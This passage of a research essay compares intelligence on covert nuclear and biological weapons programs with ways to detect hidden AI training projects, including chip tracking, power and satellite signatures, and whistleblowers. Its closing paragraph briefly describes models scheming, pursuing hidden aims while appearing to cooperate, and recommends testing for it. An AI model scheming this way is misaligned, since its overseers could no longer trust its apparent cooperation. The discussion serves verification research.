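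Houghton blames mirror imaging, Groves's assumption that the Soviets would build a bomb the way the Americans had. In a later book he puts more weight on organization, because Groves had controlled all atomic intelligence during the war and the government then split the work among several agencies. Jackson and colleagues, who review the book, are not persuaded. The Americans established that Germany had no bomb mainly by invading it and questioning its physicists, and no reorganization could have given them such access to Soviet laboratories. Lack of access better explains why the Americans knew so little, but not why they were so confident, since it should have led them to consider a wider range of dates, including earlier ones.

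South Africa hid less of its nuclear program than its reputation suggests. It announced in 1970 that it had a new way to enrich uranium, and in 1976 the CIA judged from published photographs that its pilot plant might enrich above 20 percent. On August 6, 1977, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev informed President Carter that a Soviet satellite had spotted apparent preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. An American satellite confirmed the sighting. Within two weeks, US agencies concluded that they might delay a South African bomb but could not prevent one, according to *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006).

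They were right, but then they largely lost track of the program. In 1983 the CIA still had no direct intelligence on anything the weapons scientists had done since the 1977 episode. In October 1984 its analysts believed South Africa had stockpiled the components of several devices. On March 24, 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had built six bombs, begun a seventh and destroyed them all. The announcement surprised most of the world, but the CIA's 1984 assessment had been roughly right, although the agency couldn't prove it at the time.

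One possible test from those years remains unexplained. On September 22, 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash somewhere in the South Atlantic. More than 40 earlier flashes of this kind had come from nuclear tests. A presidential panel thought an object had probably hit the satellite, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and analysts at several weapons laboratories disagreed. Those who believed the flash was a test suspected South Africa, Israel or both.

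### Libya, Syria and North Korea

In March 2003, as the Iraq war began, a son of the Libyan leader Muammar Qadhafi and Libya's intelligence chief told British intelligence that they wanted to "clear the air" about their weapons programs, but for months they refused to let anyone verify what they said. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) describes how a separate operation broke the deadlock. American and British spies had spent years infiltrating the A. Q. Khan network, and that autumn they learned that a ship called the *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

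The ship's German owners and the Italian government cooperated, and on October 3 officials at an Italian port removed five containers of parts labeled as used machinery. Four days later a British officer confronted the Libyans with the evidence. They let in foreign experts that month, acknowledged a nuclear weapons program in December and publicly renounced it on December 19. The seizure probably kept Libya from making only a partial confession, but it did not cause Libya to consider disarming, since the talks had begun six months earlier.

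George Tenet, then director of the CIA, argued that acting against Khan's network before the picture was complete would have left part of it intact. But during the wait, Khan went on supplying his customers, including Iran. Even with Libya's cooperation, the American and British teams there missed several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent, which the new government found after Qadhafi fell in 2011. The teams found no biological weapons program, although American officials had said they were concerned about one.

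Syria built a plutonium-producing reactor above ground, using a North Korean design. According to *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018), American intelligence missed the early phases of construction. Israel bombed the reactor in 2007. Vipin Narang told MIT that Syria had come "within weeks of the finish line", which presumably means a finished reactor. To get a bomb, Syria would still have had to run the reactor, separate plutonium from its fuel and build the weapon.

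The IAEA learned of the Syrian site from Western governments only after the bombing, and took several more years to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Syria's explanations were poor. For example, it told inspectors that some suspicious material was for hospital radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid.

North Korea's main plutonium site, at Yongbyon, was fairly easy to watch. In 1984 the CIA recognized that a reactor under construction there could make plutonium for weapons. Uranium enrichment was harder to follow. *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019) cites reports from as early as the mid-1980s that North Korea was buying suitable equipment. In 1999 the US Energy Department judged that the work was at a first stage and had Pakistani help. When an American envoy raised the program in October 2002, North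 Korean officials denied it, then ambiguously admitted it the next day. By November the CIA was telling Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

Four years earlier, American intelligence had raised a false alarm. After North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium work, analysts began searching the rest of the country for secret sites. DIA had already predicted that North Korea would continue its weapons program whatever it signed. In 1998 it concluded that a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri was a copy of the Yongbyon plutonium plants. In May 1999, in return for 400,000 tons of food aid, North Korea let in American inspectors, who found the site unsuitable for a reactor or reprocessing. North Korea did cheat, as DIA had predicted, but with a different technology and at a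 different place.

### Eight programs compared

The table also includes the three programs from earlier sections. Several dates are approximate, because programs rarely have a clear beginning and governments do not publish all their suspicions.

| Program | Work began | First outside suspicion | Firm outside knowledge | What exposed it | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Early 1940s | By 1945 | 1949 | The first test | A working bomb |
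| Biopreparat | Early 1970s | 1975 | 1989 | A defector | Weapons development at many sites |
| South African bomb | 1970s | By 1977 | 1993 | The government's announcement | Six bombs, already destroyed |
| Iraqi enrichment | About 1982 | Late 1980s, for centrifuges | 1991 | War, inspectors and a defector | A thousandth of a significant quantity from its main plant |
| North Korean enrichment | 1980s or 1990s | Mid-1980s | 2002 | Purchases abroad | A plant under construction |
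| Libyan bomb | 1990s or earlier | Well before 2003 | Late 2003 | Spies in the supply network, then a seized cargo | Parts for thousands of centrifuges |
| Syrian reactor | Early 2000s | By 2007 | 2007 | Foreign intelligence | A nearly finished reactor |
| India's 1998 test | March 1998 | Hours before the test | May 11, 1998 | The test | Three exploded devices |

Outsiders often suspected a program long before they understood it. The gap was 14 years for Biopreparat, about 16 for South Africa and about 17 for North Korean enrichment. Four of the eight programs had already produced the capability they were hiding by the time outsiders had firm knowledge of it. That proportion does not show how often covert programs succeed, because these cases are famous partly for having surprised people.

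People who knew about the programs revealed much of what came to light. Defectors described Biopreparat and Iraq's separators, South Africa's president described its bombs, and spies in Khan's network learned of the Libyan shipment. Two programs came to light because they set off explosions. Satellites gave the first clear sign of South Africa's program, but analysts who had pictures of Iraq's main plant did not recognize it. Inspectors were not the first to discover any of the eight programs, though they supplied most of the proof about Iraq.

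Baker similarly found no country where the IAEA's ordinary procedures had led inspectors to an undeclared nuclear plant. The agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared plants in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it began mainly because of intelligence tips, and in Iraq it was using the special powers it gained after the 1991 war.

### The record of treaty members

By Baker's count, seven countries have sought nuclear weapons while non-nuclear members of the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None is known to have acquired one while still a member. North Korea came closest, but it announced its final withdrawal in January 2003, more than three years before its first test. In 1993, however, US agencies thought North Korea probably already had one or two bombs. If they were right, it acquired them while still a member.

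Inspectors deserve only part of the credit for stopping these programs. Under the basic safeguards agreement, they missed secret plants in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons research in Yugoslavia, and South Korean purchases abroad. The exception was North Korea, where they caught a false plutonium declaration. War, bombing, foreign pressure or a change of mind stopped most of the programs. Seven cases are also too few to show that a secret program is very unlikely to produce a bomb. If each country had had a one-in-four chance of getting one, there would still have been about a 13 percent chance that all seven failed.

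The best evidence that safeguards work concerns the material they cover. Baker found no country that had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, though Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to use safeguarded material. Inspections therefore probably pushed countries that cheated toward secret plants, which are slower and more expensive to build. The delay gives other governments more time to respond, but only if somebody finds the plants.

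The Additional Protocol has rarely been tested against a weapons program. Iran is the only country Baker identifies as pursuing weapons while applying the protocol, and inspectors did find signs of undeclared work there. Even where no weapons program has been identified, inspectors can take years to reach a conclusion. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol in force for undeclared nuclear activity.

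### How accurate the estimates were

Alex Bollfrass, a researcher at Harvard, used declassified files to compare how well American, British, East German and West German intelligence tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. Writing for Good Authority, Bollfrass reported that the American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while the continental European services were wrong about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. In the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, Bollfrass argues that the CIA, despite its well-known failure to detect Israel's secret nuclear site at Dimona, still did better than other services.

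An accuracy of 90 percent may overstate how well analysts detect secret programs, because a high overall score depends partly on how many easy cases it includes. If eight of 100 countries have secret programs, analysts who report no programs at all will be right 92 percent of the time and miss all eight. The Americans and British clearly did better than that, since they followed many real programs for years.

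Bollfrass found that analysts did worse on large and complex programs, and on those that also produced nuclear power. They did better where the IAEA inspected more strictly, even though inspectors checked only declared plants. They did worse on programs that imported a lot, although foreign orders should leave evidence. British and American intelligence, for example, watched Khan early in his career as a buyer and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Programs that rely on imports may be harder to judge because a state that buys finished equipment can skip years of development, so its progress comes in jumps.

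Other scholars have found that American agencies made nearly the opposite error, predicting far more nuclear-armed states than emerged. They think this happened partly because analysts focused on what a country could build instead of what it wanted.

Both findings can be true. An agency might predict that ten countries will build a bomb within a decade. If only four do, but each finishes two years earlier than expected, the agency has overestimated how many countries would succeed and underestimated how quickly the successful ones would do it.

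The best available figures on overprediction also show that it did not last. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions, made between 1957 and 1966, and found that almost 80 percent were correct. The percentages in Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* imply the following numbers of errors.

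| Period | Testable assessments | Wrongly expected a country to seek or get weapons | Wrongly expected it not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 43 | 18 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 156 | 8 | 13 |

Nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 42 percent of assessments to 5 percent. The share of misses barely changed, from 9 percent to 8. By the 1960s, misses were the more common error in these forecasts too, though by much less than ten to one. Analysts also became better at judging how confident to be. Only 43 percent of what they called certain in 1957–58 turned out to be true, compared with 94 percent in 1960–66.

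Miller concludes that the forecasts improved because the agencies learned from their early mistakes. New satellites are a less likely explanation, because they photographed mainly China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea, while the forecasts improved most for Japan and America's European allies. The study is limited as evidence about hidden programs, because more than a third of the assessments concerned West Germany, Japan, Sweden, Canada and Italy, none of which built a bomb. Only one of the three assessments of South Africa, which did build one, was correct.

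The findings of the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount are harder to reconcile with Bollfrass's. Their conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), also concerns the progress of individual programs and covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have attempted a bomb. It concludes that the United States overestimated these programs much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. It attributes this mainly to policy, and less to culture and organization.

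Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. A study limited to countries that probably tried to build a bomb leaves out most of the cases that are easy to assess, so it should find lower accuracy. That does not explain why the studies find errors in opposite directions. The results may also depend on how scholars count estimates that change over time. In May 1988 the CIA saw "no evidence" that North Korea was pursuing a weapon, which was probably an underestimate. Five years later, US agencies thought it probably had one, which was probably an overestimate. A scholar who counts North Korea only once could reasonably record it as either kind of error.

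The conflict is therefore real, and it is still unclear whether analysts more often underestimate or overestimate covert programs. The cases suggest that the direction of the error may depend on analysts' recent experience. They underestimated Iraq's programs before 1991 and, after that surprise, overestimated them in 2002. If recent experience does matter, the average error over several decades is a poor guide to the next estimate.

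### Programs that nobody found

These counts all leave out programs that outsiders never discovered. Narang counts 19 states that tried to build a bomb. If nine out of ten such efforts eventually become known, the true number is about 21, and if only seven out of ten do, it is about 27. Nobody can tell from the 19 known cases which figure is closer, because the list would be the same either way.

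Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs have stayed hidden. States want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, so those that succeed have a reason to tell others. Of the ten states that have acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. New leaders may also expose what their predecessors did. Changes in leadership or incentives led to at least partial disclosure in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

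A third reason is that successful programs are harder to hide. They need a plant for making bomb material and usually a test, and hundreds or thousands of people may know about them, so a secret arsenal that has lasted for decades is unlikely. A few scientists who worked on a design for two years and then stopped would be much easier to miss. Because the missing cases are mostly failures, leaving them out makes hidden programs look more successful than they are.

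The missing cases also make detection look more reliable than it is. If outsiders found ten programs before those programs produced a bomb and never noticed another five, a study of the known cases would report ten successes out of ten. Recent programs are especially likely to be missing. Outsiders had no firm knowledge of Biopreparat or South Africa's bombs until more than 15 years after the work began, so a similar program that began in 2015 might still be unknown today.

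These limits are weaker for biological weapons. A state that wants to use them secretly gains nothing by announcing them, and it can develop them without an enrichment plant or a nuclear test. Nobody can safely assume that undiscovered biological programs are as rare as undiscovered nuclear ones.

Successes that get little attention cause the opposite bias, making detection seem rarer than it is. In the 1970s the United States learned early that Taiwan and South Korea were seeking nuclear weapons and pressed both to stop. Few people remember these cases because no crisis followed. Bollfrass points out that legislators and journalists investigate failures, so the public sees an unrepresentative sample of what intelligence agencies do.

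### Why strategic warning has been better

Outsiders have been better at warning that a state might get a bomb (strategic warning) than at warning of a particular step (tactical warning). They had followed India's capability for decades but still missed its tests. US agencies foresaw in 1977 that they could not stop South Africa for good, but they needed a Soviet tip to find its test site. According to Bollfrass, American intelligence warned for decades, with roughly correct timing, that North Korea would become able to threaten the US mainland, but it failed to predict particular nuclear and missile tests.

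Strategic warning is easier than tactical warning because the evidence builds up slowly. A reactor takes years to build, a rivalry may last for decades, and analysts who miss one clue will probably get another. A tactical clue may exist for only a few hours, at a site where the state is taking the most care to hide it. The state's leaders may also not have decided yet what to do. Froscher borrows a distinction between puzzles, which the right facts can solve, and mysteries, such as what a government will decide. Analysts could work out how much plutonium North Korea's reactor could make, but they couldn't tell from the reactor alone whether North Korea meant to use the plutonium in bombs. Even reprocessing was ambiguous, because the reactor's used fuel corroded in storage and had to be reprocessed anyway.

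Many strategic warnings are also too vague to be proved wrong, such as a warning that a state may someday build a bomb. Miller had to leave out 54 assessments, about a fifth of the total, because analysts had written that a country "might" or "could" seek weapons. The record of strategic warning is probably good, but not as good as a list of remembered warnings suggests.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is an exception. The CIA failed to foresee that the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba, but analysts identified the missiles before they were ready to fire. Bollfrass thinks this probably improved the chances of a peaceful outcome. A late warning can still be useful if it comes before the threshold and the government receiving it can act on it.

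Sokolski's report draws on eight case histories and discussions with more than 50 officials and scholars. He concludes that a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason governments failed to act. American officials understood Pakistan's progress well, but they had other priorities and were reluctant to press the country. They moved quickly against the South Korean and Taiwanese programs, partly because Congress was watching and relations with China were at stake. Sokolski recommends taking modest steps while the evidence is still ambiguous, because only drastic options may remain once it is conclusive. This would mean acting on some false alarms, but pressing an ally to explain a purchase does far less harm than a mistaken invasion.

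## Detecting hidden AI projects and capabilities

No international agreement yet limits how powerful an AI system a state or company may build. Researchers have proposed several, and any of them would give some members a reason to cheat. A covert AI project is AI development hidden from those entitled to know of it, such as the other parties to an agreement. There is no record of detected and missed AI projects comparable to the one for nuclear programs, so research from 2025 and 2026 mostly estimates what a hidden project would need and which of its traces outsiders could see.

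During training, a leading AI model learns by processing huge amounts of data on thousands of specialized chips. Researchers commonly measure this work in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, and compare other chips with the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. A large training run needs a lot of electricity and cooling, so it leaves physical traces much as an enrichment plant does.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. They compared eight proposals and found that they focus mostly on chips already under monitoring. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the hardware needed for a dangerous model shrinks. Nuclear inspectors had a similar weakness before 1991. The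 search also has to let outsiders detect cheating before the cheater gains any meaningful advantage, according to the standard in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

### Counting the chips

AI chips are easier to control at the source than centrifuges. Many countries can build a simple centrifuge, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips. Three firms make the special memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Monitors could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory.

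Chips already sold are harder to trace. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 percent, can be traced to the company that owns them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

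The real limit is probably much lower, because reaching this one would require a single owner to collect nearly all the missing chips. If they were H100s, they would also draw about 1,300 megawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. But a million chips could be split into a hundred clusters of 10,000, which would be much harder to find than one giant site.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's public survey has located data centers that hold only 15 percent of the chips, partly because it covers only large sites. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a proposal for a US-China agreement, give the more reassuring figure that about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data centers that their owners could declare. Both figures can be right, because owners could declare sites that outsiders may not have found yet. If the same share applies to chips,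 the remaining 1 percent is about 200,000 chips.

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is inferred smuggling that nobody caught. A treaty that tracked every chip from the factory would presumably allow less smuggling. Smuggled chips may also end up in ordinary businesses, so the figure does not measure covert AI projects.

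Chip purchases leave records, as purchases for nuclear programs did. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or fewer than 450 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025, and its owners may have ties to China. Large imports are therefore visible in trade data, but it can be hard to tell who is behind them.

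The Chinese military publishes records of some of its purchases. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of military procurement documents and concludes that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. A government hiding a project from its treaty partners would probably not publish its orders, so public records are better evidence about ordinary buyers than about a covert project.

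AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that a skilled Chinese effort, begun a year before an agreement, could acquire 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The range is an 80 percent confidence interval, and the forecasting group says that its members' intuitions differed and that it remains quite uncertain.

A project that small would advance slowly on its own. The group's best guess is that when AI systems are rapidly improving AI, cutting research computing power to a tenth makes progress about six times slower. If the same held for another factor of ten, a project with 1 percent of its rivals' computing power would be about 36 times slower.

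### How detection changes with size

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. This is almost exactly the combined capacity of the transformers at Tarmiya, Iraq's main enrichment plant. A big power supply helps outsiders find a site, but they still have to recognize what the site is for.

Analysts today have an advantage over those who studied Tarmiya because they know what a data center looks like. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists transmission lines and waste heat among the signs that satellites can detect. These signs are weaker for smaller clusters. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten for the three smaller sizes and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

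| H100 chips, or the equivalent | Power | Cooling | Chance of recognition from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 megawatts | Very large plant | High |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units, as on hospitals and hotels | Low |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Almost none |

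A cluster of 10,000 chips fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower on such a small building is a useful clue. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container and needs only the kind of air-conditioning unit found on 43 percent of US commercial buildings, so seeing one of these units is very weak evidence of a hidden cluster.

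The number of places to check also grows as clusters get smaller. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide can draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 can draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use about as much electricity as a 100-chip cluster. If monitors screened two million electricity customers with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, they would still have about 2,000 innocent sites to rule out.

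The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. It comes mainly from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also conclude that outsiders could not confidently rule out even a site with 100,000 chips if a state were hiding it, although hiding it would be difficult.

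### Data centers under the sea

The sea could hide a data center and absorb its heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that a well-funded state could probably train a leading model underwater on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only at great cost and with long delays.

They estimate that the site would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which existing submarine cables could supply. Repairs would be the main obstacle. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. The servers failed at about an eighth of the usual rate, but nobody could repair those that failed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions occurred about every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 chips would have one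 about every half hour, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand.

Once the site was running, satellites would probably not notice its heat in most coastal waters, and underwater microphones might confuse it with other marine equipment. Outsiders would have a better chance of detecting it during construction. The world has only about 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay suitable power cables, and 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need hulls similar to the site's. Satellites can track the ships and monitor the shipyards. Vessels would also have to keep returning to the site for repairs.

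Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites less likely than underground ones or data centers inside ordinary industrial buildings, so their study is reassuring only about one unusual hiding place. It also suggests that monitoring should begin before an agreement takes effect, because outsiders who start looking after construction ends will miss the best evidence.

### Inspectors, interviews and insiders

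*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check projects that use thousands of chips for months. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two use outside devices that record data passing between chips or physical measurements such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Satellite images are only a supplement to these six methods.

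The technical methods are less mature than the human ones. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain possible to defeat until researchers make substantial progress, whereas governments could set up whistleblower programs and interviews with little preparation. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is fairly optimistic that, with serious effort, states could verify rules for AI work in data centers within a few years. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Chinese and Western researchers, describes methods at varying stages of maturity.

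*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that in about a day, a power meter outside the chips could usually detect training hidden within other declared work, and that hiding it made the training much more expensive. But someone has to install the meter, so the method works only at sites that inspectors already know about.

Accounting for computing power raises a problem familiar from large plutonium plants, where a small percentage error can amount to a lot of material. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours each task uses. They think cheating could defeat the basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. At a company with a million chips, that error would equal the work of 60,000 chips, enough for a major project.

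An anomaly in such records may also have an innocent cause. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that random checks have to catch a secret cheater only once. But a cheater can blame the mismatch on a faulty chip or a software bug. As with nuclear material, inspectors would need a way to investigate discrepancies, and governments would have to decide in advance how many unexplained ones to tolerate.

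Inspectors also need a right to visit undeclared places. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site and doesn't allow the inspected state to refuse. No member has ever used that right. The IAEA's special inspections had a similar history, so a right to inspect does little if governments are afraid to use it.

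Insiders exposed several of the best-hidden weapons programs, and a large AI project would have many insiders. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 0.1 percent chance per year of revealing it. The chance that at least one person talks within three years is then 95 percent if 1,000 people know and 14 percent if 50 do.

This calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is unlikely where the state watches them closely, as it did at Biopreparat. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers money and their families asylum. The payments would be modeled on an American program for reporting financial crimes, which pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for relatives might have brought more people forward in Iraq.

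### Verifying limits on research

Even a complete list of large data centers would not show who is inventing better ways to train AI. Scher considers how governments could verify an agreement restricting this research. About half of the innovations behind two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric ovens. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

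Many ideas that work in small experiments on a few chips fail in a large model, and some of the most important innovations help large models much more than small ones. Researchers at the frontier therefore eventually need more hardware, which makes them easier to detect.

Scher lists 28 ways to monitor research. For secret projects, whistleblowers come first, followed by intelligence gathering, interviews and search warrants. Known AI companies might have resident auditors, like the inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and AI tools could screen their code for forbidden work. These measures would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and Scher warns that some of the 28 may prove undesirable.

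The number of people to watch is manageable. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter most, and guesses that a ban would cut total research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, a range Scher calls speculative. Automating research could make detection methods that depend on people less useful, because AI systems can do the work without tipping off a journalist or defecting. But monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

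Flyorov was alerted to the American bomb project when scientists stopped publishing, but such silence is no longer much of a clue to a hidden AI project. OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3 in 2020, and Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how models improve with more computing power. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls such openness a historical norm that the industry should restore. If companies now withhold such details for ordinary commercial reasons, a laboratory that stops publishing looks much like its competitors.

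### How far the comparison with weapons holds

A large training run, like an enrichment plant, needs scarce equipment and a conspicuous building. AI research also resembles Biopreparat, because the same people, tools and experiments can serve lawful and forbidden purposes. An AI agreement could avoid part of this problem by banning all work above a certain size, so that inspectors would not have to determine its purpose. Such a ban would be much harder to apply to small experiments.

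| | Weapons programs | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Uranium-235 or plutonium for nuclear weapons; none for most biological ones | Advanced chips |
| Main physical traces | Heat, gases, power use and large plants, depending on the method | Power use, heat and large data centers |
| Lawful uses | Reactor fuel, medicine, vaccines | Most of the economy |
| Agreed dangerous amount | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235; none for microbes | None |
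| Need for the state's own plant | Nearly always | Not if it can rent chips elsewhere |
| Ease of copying | Nuclear material cannot be copied, though microbes multiply | A finished model copies exactly |

There is no agreed threshold for dangerous AI training, and the choice of threshold affects how easily violations can be detected. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four cap training compute, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹ⵠoperations a second. If a project achieved 40 percent of that in practice, 1,000 chips would reach the lowest cap in about a month, but 100,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach the highest. A project that exceeds the highest cap will probably be large enough to be seen by satellite, but one that exceeds only the lowest may not be. A lower cap is safer if everyone obeys it, but compliance is harder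 to verify.

Any limit on computing power also becomes less effective over time. The IAEA has used the same figure of 25 kg for decades because the physics of a uranium bomb does not change. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given AI capability, and better chips fit more computing power into a smaller building. If the number of chips needed fell by half every year, a project that needs 100,000 today would need 10,000 in a little over three years and 1,000 in less than seven. It would have the same capability but drop from the top row of the earlier table to the third. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit as these projects became smaller and harder to find.

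A project's chips may also be in another country. FDD (2026) reported in June that chip orders to Southeast Asia, where many Chinese companies have subsidiaries, had surged during a boom in data center construction. Satellites searching a suspected state's own territory would miss chips it used remotely. But renting computing power also leaves evidence with the data center's owner, who has a contract, payments and a record of use. An agreement that left out the main host countries would give up much of that evidence.

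The largest difference between AI and nuclear weapons may be that an AI model can be copied. Spies helped the Soviet Union design its first bomb, but the country still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model has the finished product and needs chips only to run it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that protecting advanced models from foreign states would take unprecedented security. A covert project with 1 percent of its rivals' computing power might therefore be much closer to them in capability than an inspector would infer, even after counting every chip.

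### The case against the nuclear comparison

Some researchers think the comparison is useful mainly for its methods. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls it "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted that the other could destroy it, so a small advantage mattered little. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have no such reason to accept restraint or even to let others monitor it, and better inspection technology would not change that.

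Daley also argues that improvements in verification can undermine one another. An AI system that analyzes data center records may catch more violations, but it may also infer more commercial and military secrets. Limiting its access protects those secrets but leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents can use to demand more inspection. Better technology may therefore worsen the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

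In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each government was deciding how much uncertainty it would accept, so no instrument could have shown which number was right. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Negotiators of an AI treaty might similarly cover large training runs and leave out research.

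This criticism applies most strongly to whether states will sign an agreement at all. Daley's own example, which is more modest than a ban, is that the United States and China would warn each other of very large training runs. This might benefit both if neither expected a lasting lead. The criticism is less relevant to whether outsiders could find a hidden cluster, which depends more on electrical power, chips and people than on strategy.

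The nuclear record can also make hidden AI projects look easier to expose than they are. A state usually has to reveal a bomb to deter anyone with it, but could use a powerful AI system for research, planning or cyberattacks without disclosing that the system exists. Some of those uses would leave traces, but outsiders might not connect them with AI. In this respect, AI is closer to biological weapons than to nuclear weapons.

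The comparison with nuclear programs also makes hidden AI projects seem harder to detect, in some ways, than they are. Almost all leading AI chips come through a few companies, and most of the chips' owners have no reason to hide them, which gives inspectors a more convenient place to start counting than nuclear inspectors ever had.

### Capabilities that outsiders do not see

A dangerous capability can also go unnoticed in a publicly known data center. Several leading developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, such as the ability to give someone with little training substantial help in making a biological weapon. A developer whose model reaches a threshold is supposed to strengthen its safeguards. But the developer usually chooses the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results itself. Baker and colleagues criticize some published frameworks for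 lacking commitments.

Developers also use models internally before releasing them, so the most capable model may not be public. A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and outsiders would then underestimate both how advanced the company is and how fast it is progressing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that safety frameworks explicitly cover internal use and include testing beforehand for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate.

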